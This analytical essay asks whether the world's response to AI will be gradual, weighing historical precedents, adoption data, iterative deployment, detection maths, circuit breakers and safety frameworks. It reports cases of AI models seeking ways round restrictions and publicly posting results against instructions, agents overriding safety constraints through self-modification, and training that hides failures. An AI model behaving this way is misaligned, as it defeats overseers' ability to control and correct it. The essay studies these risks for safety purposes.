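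*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, explains that most technologies improve without jumps because they combine many small inventions, and a version that lacks one of them usually still works fairly well. Guns improved this way for centuries. Nuclear weapons are an exception because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. Aircraft are another, because so few people were working on flight that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. The RSA records of September 2026 resemble the aircraft example because they fell quickly once AI agents made a neglected project cheap.

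### Electricity needed new factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but many of the first factories to use electricity only replaced the steam engine with a large motor. They kept the shafts and belts, and saved little.

The larger gains came from putting a motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done instead of crowding them around a shaft, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces this change from 1880 to 1930 and finds that higher output from the same labour and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

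In 1990 the economist Paul David used the history of electrification in American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and did not supply half until the early 1920s. By 1930 the figure was about 80 per cent, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

Technology was only part of the reason for the delay. Owners did not want to scrap working equipment, and the new layout required them to recruit, train and pay workers differently. They had more reason to redesign once mains power became cheaper and more reliable and limits on immigration made American workers more expensive, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also reject a purely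 technological explanation, and compare the United States with Britain to show how much national conditions mattered.

This is good evidence that the benefits of a useful technology can be delayed for decades until organisations change, but weaker evidence that the economic response will be smooth when it comes. By David's figures, productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. By 1929, productivity was about 60 per cent higher than it would have been had the old trend continued from 1919. David linked roughly half of the acceleration to electric motors. His estimate uses industry totals because few records of individual factories remain after the destruction of census manuscripts.

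### Nuclear weapons needed few users

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Two weeks after the first, the Soviet government set up a special committee to speed up its own bomb project. The United States created Strategic Air Command in March 1946, and by 1948 its plans for war with the Soviet Union centered on an atomic air offensive. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

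Throughout this period, only one country had nuclear bombs, and in mid-1946 it had about nine. A survey of how widely armies used them would have shown almost no adoption, even as the two strongest military powers reorganised around them. Countries agreed on rules much later, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Some of the response to nuclear weapons came before they existed. The American government began its bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The project became one of the largest research programmes in history, although Germany never came close to building a bomb.

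The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 produced a similar reaction in peacetime. The launch used a missile that AI Impacts counts as a 500-year jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Within a year the United States had created a space agency and a military research agency, and had passed a law to fund science education. American officials were responding to what the rocket implied about Soviet missiles, since Sputnik itself did little besides transmit a radio signal.

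War and rivalry explain much of this speed. Armies also employ staff to plan for what an enemy may do next, whereas a factory owner in 1900 could wait to see whether electric motors worked for others.

### New technologies reach countries sooner

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. Countries adopted a technology about 45 years after its invention on average, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found an average lag of roughly a century for eighteenth-century spinning machinery and about 13 years for mobile phones.

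An adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Comin and Mestieri found that poorer countries had been catching up in arrival times while falling further behind in how intensively they used new technologies. Shorter lags are therefore a reason to expect AI to reach most countries quickly, but not to expect their economies to reorganise as fast.

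### Smooth totals can hide local breaks

The rise of Chinese exports after 1990 was a trade shock, not a new technology, but it gives unusually detailed evidence of how an economy absorbs a rapid change. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those that made goods China was starting to export, such as furniture, with those that made other things. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from causes within the United States, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries.

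Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007. In places exposed to this competition, fewer people worked and more claimed disability and other benefits. Workers did not move away in large numbers, although many economists had expected them to. In a 2021 paper, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that employment and incomes in these places were still depressed in 2019, about nine years after Chinese competition had levelled off.

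Little of this was visible in national figures. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in 2000 and 4.6 per cent in 2007. A study by Daron Acemoglu, with Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price, put the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at up to 2.4 million jobs, or about 200,000 a year. Roughly 50 million American jobs end in an ordinary year through resignations, dismissals and retirements, so a loss of 200,000 is less than half a per cent of normal turnover.

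Nicholas Bloom and colleagues dispute the national total, finding no net loss of jobs because employment in services grew as manufacturing shrank. But the new jobs were mostly in other places and suited people with more education, so even if they are right, a furniture town was no better off. A government that watched only national employment would have had no reason to act until the local damage was well established.

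### The case for a gradual response to AI

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the fullest argument that AI will change the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. Their argument has five premises.

1. Invention, application and diffusion are separate. A laboratory invents a better language model, a company turns it into a product, people start to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. A sudden improvement in the model does not by itself speed up the later stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank slides based on the paper, gives each stage its own measure, from benchmarks for models to economic indicators for diffusion.
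2. Safety slows adoption where mistakes are costly. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people, such as assessing criminals or insurance customers. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution makes sense. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.
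3. Organisations change slowly even where mistakes are cheap. Electrification is the main example, and the delay came from redesigning factories and jobs.
4. Useful applications need experience in the real world. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to collect data. Much of what an office worker knows is also written down nowhere.
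5. Automation changes which work is valuable. Once machines do a task cheaply, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the whole economy is unlikely to become automatable at one moment.

The separation of stages is hard to dispute, and it explains why a large gain on a benchmark may change little outside the laboratory. The remaining premises are about speed, and AI might weaken the obstacles they describe. Kapoor and Narayanan call their forecast a median outcome but don't give probabilities for it.

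In a follow-up essay of May 2026, they and their colleagues also note that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. For misuse, they rely instead on the argument that society can strengthen its defences, so *AI as Normal Technology* gives no reason to expect hackers to adapt gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their restatement of September 2025, adds that social effects are harder to predict than technical progress. It gives the example of people forming attachments to chatbots, which surprised most observers.

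### Why AI might spread faster

Software can spread quickly because it needs no new factories. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of students at an elite American college had adopted generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. The tools were free and ran on devices the students already owned. Organisations often take longer than individual students because they have to change how they work, as factories did after installing electric wiring. A hospital, for example, needs agreement from doctors, insurers and regulators.

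Workers can also adopt AI without asking their employers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Kapoor and Narayanan look at the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones set the pace. It cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Kapoor and Narayanan answer with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The surveys asked different questions, and none shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

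The AI Futures Project's more important point is that AI could have large effects even if only a few organizations adopt it. The project is mainly concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory might use AI to speed up its research, or an army might use it to plan operations, while most offices work as before. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for this than electricity.

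AI could also speed its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the view that highly capable systems would adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the buildings they were installed in. AI might also reduce the high cost of customising a general system for a particular firm, which Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* identifies as an obstacle.

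Suppose customisation costs £200,000 and saves £100 per employee a year. Only firms with more than 2,000 employees recover the cost within a year. If coding agents cut the cost to £20,000, firms with more than 200 employees do, and there are roughly ten times as many. Because firms vary so much in size, adoption grows gradually if the cost falls gradually, but firms of every size can benefit at once if one new product makes customisation unnecessary. Cheaper software would not remove the delays from liability, licensing and clinical trials, which Kapoor and Narayanan expect to persist however capable AI becomes.

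Finally, people can respond to a technology before anyone has adopted it. The American bomb project and the market falls of 2025 and 2026 both began this way. The gradualist argument barely applies to such responses, because it is about how long it takes to put a capability to use.

### Adoption, jobs and output in 2025 and 2026

AI has spread very quickly by simple counts of users. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 per cent of American employees use AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites a study of an American university where adoption was 2.34 times as fast as standard diffusion benchmarks. It also warns that few researchers have built quantitative models of how AI spreads, and argues that adoption through networks of people can boom and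 bust instead of following a steady curve.

The spread looks slower when measured by how much people use the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI raised output by a quarter during those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. Firms also lagged behind their employees. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent in August 2025.

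The restatement of September 2025 gives an example of how little people may use the tools they already have. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which selected a model automatically. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as a success for patient product design. It also shows that use can change suddenly when a company alters a default for hundreds of millions of people, because they don't have to learn anything.

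Studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records, and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used American payroll data and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

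Both findings could be true. Firms may have stopped hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours, and a study of existing workers would miss that. But the payroll data can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, such as higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, finds modest effects in labour surveys and official records and larger ones in experiments and online freelancing. The effects on freelancers are a useful warning because clients can replace them without reorganising a company. As with Chinese imports, a few occupations could suffer severe losses even if the national unemployment rate were 4 per cent.

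Some predictions of job losses have also failed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect, a British magazine, reported nine years later that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than it had in 2016.

Software is the clearest example of how a task can speed up without output rising as much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads.

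A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose coding takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes only the coding faster, by a factor of 2.8, a release takes 77 per cent of the time it used to, so developers can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56 per cent more. (The 36 per cent is only illustrative, because activity is not the same as speed.) The calculation supports the gradualists as long as people do the remaining work. A jump could come from a system that reviewed and tested code as quickly as it wrote it, which would remove the limit.

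Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the effects of the stock-market boom. The gain is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Furman called the evidence of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large". By contrast, American shares lost value equal to nearly a tenth of annual GDP on 5 November 2026, partly because expectations about AI had changed.

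The economic data so far fit *AI as Normal Technology* fairly well, but they don't refute its critics, most of whom also expect small effects at this stage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that weak aggregate effects may mean slow integration or the start of a productivity J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising and see the gains later. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that impacts may arrive gradually "at first", but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The time firms take to reorganise around each new generation of AI would be a more telling measure. If it shrank with every generation, that would count against the gradualists even if GDP were still growing at its usual rate.

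### How much the comparison is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan rely mainly on three precedents for a slow economic response: electricity, computers and the internet. Three cases are too few to rule out a high chance of abrupt change. If each major technology had a 60 per cent chance of transforming the economy abruptly, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all three were slow. Twenty independent cases, all slow, would make a chance above 14 per cent hard to believe, but economists don't have 20 comparable technologies.

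Writers also choose their cases knowing how they turned out. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it eventually spread everywhere, and they study its slow start because its later success made that start puzzling. Writers who choose nuclear weapons are picking one of the largest jumps in AI Impacts' collection. A fairer test would list the technologies that well-informed people considered important when they were new, then record how quickly economies and states responded to each, but nobody appears to have done this.

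None of the earlier technologies could act on its own. AI agents can already write software, search for security flaws and carry out long tasks, so they could do some of the work that used to slow adoption. There is no historical case from which to estimate how much this would speed it up. But people would still have to agree, retrain or change the law, and history does provide evidence of how quickly they do so, which may not have changed much since 1900. Electrification is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon hospitals will reorganise around AI, but a poor guide to how soon an army will react to a rival's new system.

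## Whether gradual release can keep the response gradual

A developer has little control over how fast governments, investors or attackers react, but it can choose how to release its own models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in small steps and learning from each before taking the next. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do people's intellectual work as well as they can, to arrive in a single leap. It could practise for that leap only by treating early systems with exaggerated caution, as it did when it held back the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each resembles the last, developers can make the next one safer by watching the current one in use, and society gets time to adapt.

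The best evidence on this question comes from a company's internal use of its own model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which a limited group of staff tried under monitoring. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, a behaviour OpenAI's tests had not revealed. The company suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model's memory for instructions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged the rest to be minor. The small release had exposed a failure while it was still easy to fix. But the users were OpenAI's own employees, so the case is only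 weak evidence of how outsiders would respond.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where the 2025 document puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks it makes the company inclined to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A developer that learns mainly from releases will rarely have such evidence before a release.

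OpenAI's argument also rests on the unstated premises that small steps cause small responses, that failures are visible, and that there is time to correct one step before the next. OpenAI supports the first by pointing to the steady growth in models' usefulness, but this is evidence about capabilities, not reactions. ChatGPT is a counterexample. In November 2022 OpenAI released a free chat interface to a model closely related to ones that programmers could already pay to use, and within about two months the service had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Many releases do cause only small responses, as OpenAI's replayed conversations suggest for the GPT-5 series, but it is difficult to recognise the exceptions in advance.

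### Failures that nobody sees

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) disputes the premise that failures are visible. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that trial and error works in most fields and would probably work for AI if people could see the problems, but he gives several reasons why they might not see them.

People can remove the signs of a problem without fixing it. Suppose a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop displaying errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks that training a model on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards whatever the raters overlook.

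Another problem is that nobody asks the right question. Suppose someone has an AI system design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and shares the plans without ever thinking to ask whether the design could become a bomb. This example is the most relevant to the world's response, because the generator passes every test and the danger comes from what other people do with the plans.

Harm can also take decades to appear. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, but signs of harm appeared early in that case. Refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, soon after sales began, and doctors were warning about exhaust fumes by the following year. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Much of the delay came after the first warnings, when an industry already depended on the product.

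Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, replied that careful iteration is unlikely to work but not certain to fail. Harms imagined an extremely cautious project trying to build an AI system that reliably accepts correction. He put the chance of ruin at 25 per cent from a jump in capability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

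0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

Harms describes the figures as thinking out loud. They also depend heavily on the assumption that the dangers are independent. If the dangers tended to occur together, the chance of success could be as high as 30 per cent with the same three numbers.

Wentworth answered that people who measure an easy substitute for what they care about are usually wrong about how the two are related. He made an exception for markets where enough customers can recognise a problem. That exception covers much ordinary AI use, since a shopper whose payment fails will complain. It doesn't cover harm to people who aren't customers, or harm that customers enjoy. OpenAI reports that training against its recorded incidents made the long-running model safer in actual use, which counts somewhat against Wentworth's worry about hidden problems. But OpenAI could count only the misbehaviour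 that its staff and monitors noticed.

### Five weeks of doubling

Suppose a released system begins to cause harm, and the harm done each week doubles every week. The developer takes three weeks to notice and two more to withdraw the system. If D is the detection time, W the withdrawal time and d the doubling time,

harm at withdrawal = starting harm × 2^((D + W)/d)

In this case, that is 2⁵, or 32 times the starting level. Slightly more than half of the total damage happens in the final week. The table changes one number at a time.

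| Change | Harm at withdrawal, relative to the original starting level |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| Starting harm is half as large | 16 |
| Withdrawal takes 1 week | 16 |
| Detection takes 1.5 weeks | 11 |
| Harm doubles every 2 weeks | 6 |
| Harm doubles every half-week | 1,024 |

The doubling time matters most because it divides the whole exponent. Unfortunately, it depends largely on how fast users adopt the system and attackers copy one another. Cutting a day from detection reduces harm as much as cutting a day from withdrawal, but detection takes longer in this example, so there is more time to cut. Real harm levels off once there are no new victims, so the formula describes only the early weeks.

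A developer can very quickly switch off a system that runs on its own computers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output during research within 35 seconds of an order. For a product that hospitals rely on, most of the withdrawal time would be spent deciding to give the order and arranging a substitute.

The interval between releases matters too. If a model's harm takes twelve weeks to show and the developer releases a new model every six weeks, two more models will be in use by then. It may be hard to tell which of the three caused the harm.

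Some developers now propose longer intervals. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved staff to security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build the next. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. In the example, 14 days is too short even for detection, whereas 60 days covers detection and withdrawal with more than three weeks to spare. But these waits apply to using AI to build better AI, so they slow the growth of capabilities without limiting how fast the public takes up a model that is already on sale.

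### Why one developer can't set the size of the step

Anthropic's delay applies only to Anthropic. Amodei wants other companies to slow down as well, and Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) asks whether any will. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Amodei's announcement, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Governments could impose a common pace, but Amodei doubts they can move quickly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

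Several small releases can also cross a threshold together. In the version of Granovetter's crowd with a spread of 12.2, suppose the mean threshold is 26 and three developers each release a product that lowers it by 0.4. The first two releases bring in one or two more people between them. The third takes the mean to 24.8, just past the fold, and everyone joins. The third release was no larger than the first two, whose small effects would have reassured its developer. Small policy surprises add up in the same way in Leeper and Zha's test for modest interventions.

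Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), W has no upper limit, and the harm grows until something else stops it. OpenAI accepts that a developer should consider how a malicious user might modify the model before publishing the weights.

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, it may be unable to withdraw what the model has published, because other people can copy it. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model publicly posted a research result against its instructions. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but others had already seen it, and six later record entries in the same contest cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries. The result was a harmless improvement in training technique, but a new method of attack could have spread the same way.

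### Systems that go on learning

Gradual release also relies on users getting the system that the developer tested. At present they mostly do, because developers freeze a model's weights before testing it. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) discusses models that would keep adjusting their weights in use. In one hypothetical example, users of a coding assistant sometimes object to a refusal by explaining that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, so the assistant learns to give way more often, even though nobody has attacked it.

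Suppose a model that keeps learning after release complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests at first, and each day's learning raises that share by a hundredth of its current value. After six months the share is 6 per cent, although no single day's change was large enough to notice.

In January 2026 such learning had not reached the most advanced models at scale. But an agent with frozen weights can still change by rewriting its own notes, tools and instructions. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes research in which accumulated experience led agents to override their original safety constraints. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) sets out a test for this, which lets agents learn from harmless tasks and compares how often harmful requests succeed before and after. Such a comparison can show that agents have become less safe overall without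 showing why. *SEABench* (2026) criticises earlier work for not establishing that self-modification rather than chance caused the failures.

Oxford AIGI suggests drift bounds, which would automatically trigger a new evaluation once a model had moved a measured distance from its tested version. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed these, and that a model which learns during constant testing may learn to pass the tests. A drift bound would also limit change only in the model, so its surroundings could still change suddenly.

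### Staged access

Giving a system to a few people first lowers the starting harm. If harm is proportional to use, starting with 1 per cent of the eventual users cuts that harm to a hundredth. It must then double 6.6 times to reach the level at which a full release would have started, which takes more than six weeks in the example. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, report that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the American government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July 2026. Project Glasswing similarly gave defenders a head start.

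A trial without incidents is limited evidence that wide release will be safe. If 1,000 people use a system without incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 incidents per 1,000 users, at 95 per cent confidence. Among 100 million users, that would be 300,000 incidents. This calculation assumes that trial users resemble everyone else, but developers choose them because they are trustworthy, so the rate among the public could be higher. Staged access also delays benefits and favours the chosen firms. It can't prevent reactions to the announcement, as the bank chiefs' meeting about Claude Mythos Preview showed.

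### Detecting a changepoint

Once a system is in wide use, a changepoint detector can watch for a break in some measurement, such as daily reports of fraud. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score:

today's score = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's score + x − k)

Here x is today's measurement, in standard deviations above its normal level, and k is an allowance, usually half the shift the detector is meant to catch. The score tends to fall back towards zero on ordinary days and builds up during a lasting rise. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold h. The table gives approximate averages for independent daily measurements and a rise of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5.

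| Alarm level h | Time between false alarms | Delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 days | 6 days |
| 5 | 2.6 years | 10 days |
| 8 | 52 years | 16 days |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 days of delay, or about 18 days if the shift is half as large. Moving from the top row to the bottom adds ten days. In that time, a harm that doubles weekly grows by a factor of 2.7, though its growth would also make the change easier to detect. A developer who watches a hundred independent measurements at h = 5 should expect a false alarm about every nine days.

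The method doesn't need change to be smooth, and it detects large jumps faster than slow drift. But it needs a stable baseline and a measurement that the harm affects. For example, a detector trained on complaints about Wentworth's generator would not have revealed that the generator could become a bomb.

### Automatic halts

An alarm saves little time if a committee then debates it for two weeks. Stock exchanges avoid this delay by halting trading automatically. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, the market closes for the day.

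The evidence on whether halts calm markets is mixed. In the flash crash of 2010, prices began to recover after a five-second pause. In March 2020 the 7 per cent rule stopped American trading on four days. On three of those days the index closed lower than when trading stopped, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12 per cent for the day. On the fourth it recovered to a loss of 5.2 per cent. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant sign that traders had rushed to sell as the limit approached.

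China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when prices moved 5 per cent and closed the market at 7 per cent. On 7 January prices hit the first limit within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, they reached the second in a minute or two, and regulators suspended the scheme that night. Economists call this the magnet effect, in which investors who fear being locked in sell early and bring the halt closer. The Chinese limits were two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American ones, which may explain much of the difference. Nobody can observe how either market would have behaved without a halt.

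For an AI service, the equivalent could be a cap on growth, such as no more than a doubling of use in a month without a review. If harm grows with use, the cap lengthens the doubling time, which matters most in the correction example. But the developer would have to turn away paying customers, and some may rush to use the service before it reaches the limit. A cap also has no effect on copies outside the developer's control. OpenAI's session monitor is already an automatic halt at the scale of one user. The company made the first version deliberately conservative and has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

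### Stress tests

A stress test estimates the effects of a specified shock, but not its likelihood. In 2009 American regulators tested 19 large banking groups against a deep recession. Ten were short of capital, by about $75 billion in total, and regulators required them to make up the shortfall. Confidence in the banks then improved, though the government had also promised to supply capital if investors would not.

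European regulators stress-tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet by November the Irish state needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Officials who fear a panic have a reason to choose a mild scenario, which makes the test easier to pass.

A developer could test a release against scenarios such as these:

- Use grows tenfold in the first week.
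- Someone steals the weights.
- Half of all attackers adopt the same working exploit overnight.
- A government suspends access without notice.

If the developer in the correction example can tolerate a hundredfold rise in harm, the release passes the test in ordinary conditions, where harm rises 32-fold. If use jumps tenfold at the start, harm rises 320-fold and the release fails. The developer would then need to cut the time it takes to detect the problem and withdraw the release from five weeks to just over three, or limit the number of users. Such tests take staff time, but this is a small burden compared with a delayed launch. They don't protect against scenarios that nobody thought to list.

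### Time for defenders

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), proposes using the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a dangerous ability is expensive, but reproducing that ability quickly becomes cheaper. An ability that first required a world-class computing cluster can often be reproduced on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Keeping it from everyone would therefore require ever more intrusive controls. But defenders can learn from the most advanced models what attackers will soon be able to do, and use the gap to repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment.

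Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier, so that preparation begins sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a necessary complement to limiting what AI systems can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) uses the term "defender's window" for defenders' brief advantage in cybersecurity, and recommends that governments help them use it.

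In hacking, the recent lag of four to seven months gives a browser maker enough time to patch, but not organisations that patch slowly. Toner concedes that the strategy could fail if several threats arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control. Defenders who plan around the lag also assume that it will change smoothly, but a theft of model weights could eliminate it overnight. Preparations that are useful whenever a threat arrives, such as faster patching, are therefore safer than a schedule that uses the whole lag.

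### When the world changes and the model does not

Developers' safety frameworks mostly tie new evaluations to changes in a model or in how it is offered. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which meant it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI based that decision on what the model could do. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release.

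The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required a new assessment when deployment conditions changed significantly, but its examples of such changes, such as publishing the weights, were OpenAI's own decisions. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A sudden change outside the company could therefore reduce protection. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. The six-month rule would have caught some outside changes, but only by coincidence.

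The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to an external trigger. Signatories agree to update a model's risk report if outside developments undermine the validity of its tests, if its use changes materially, or if a similar model is involved in a serious incident. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Each company still judges what counts as material, and has a commercial reason to decide that little has changed. A numerical rule would leave less room for this. It could require a company to repeat its misuse tests within two weeks whenever monthly use doubles or a downloadable model matches its system's score on hacking.
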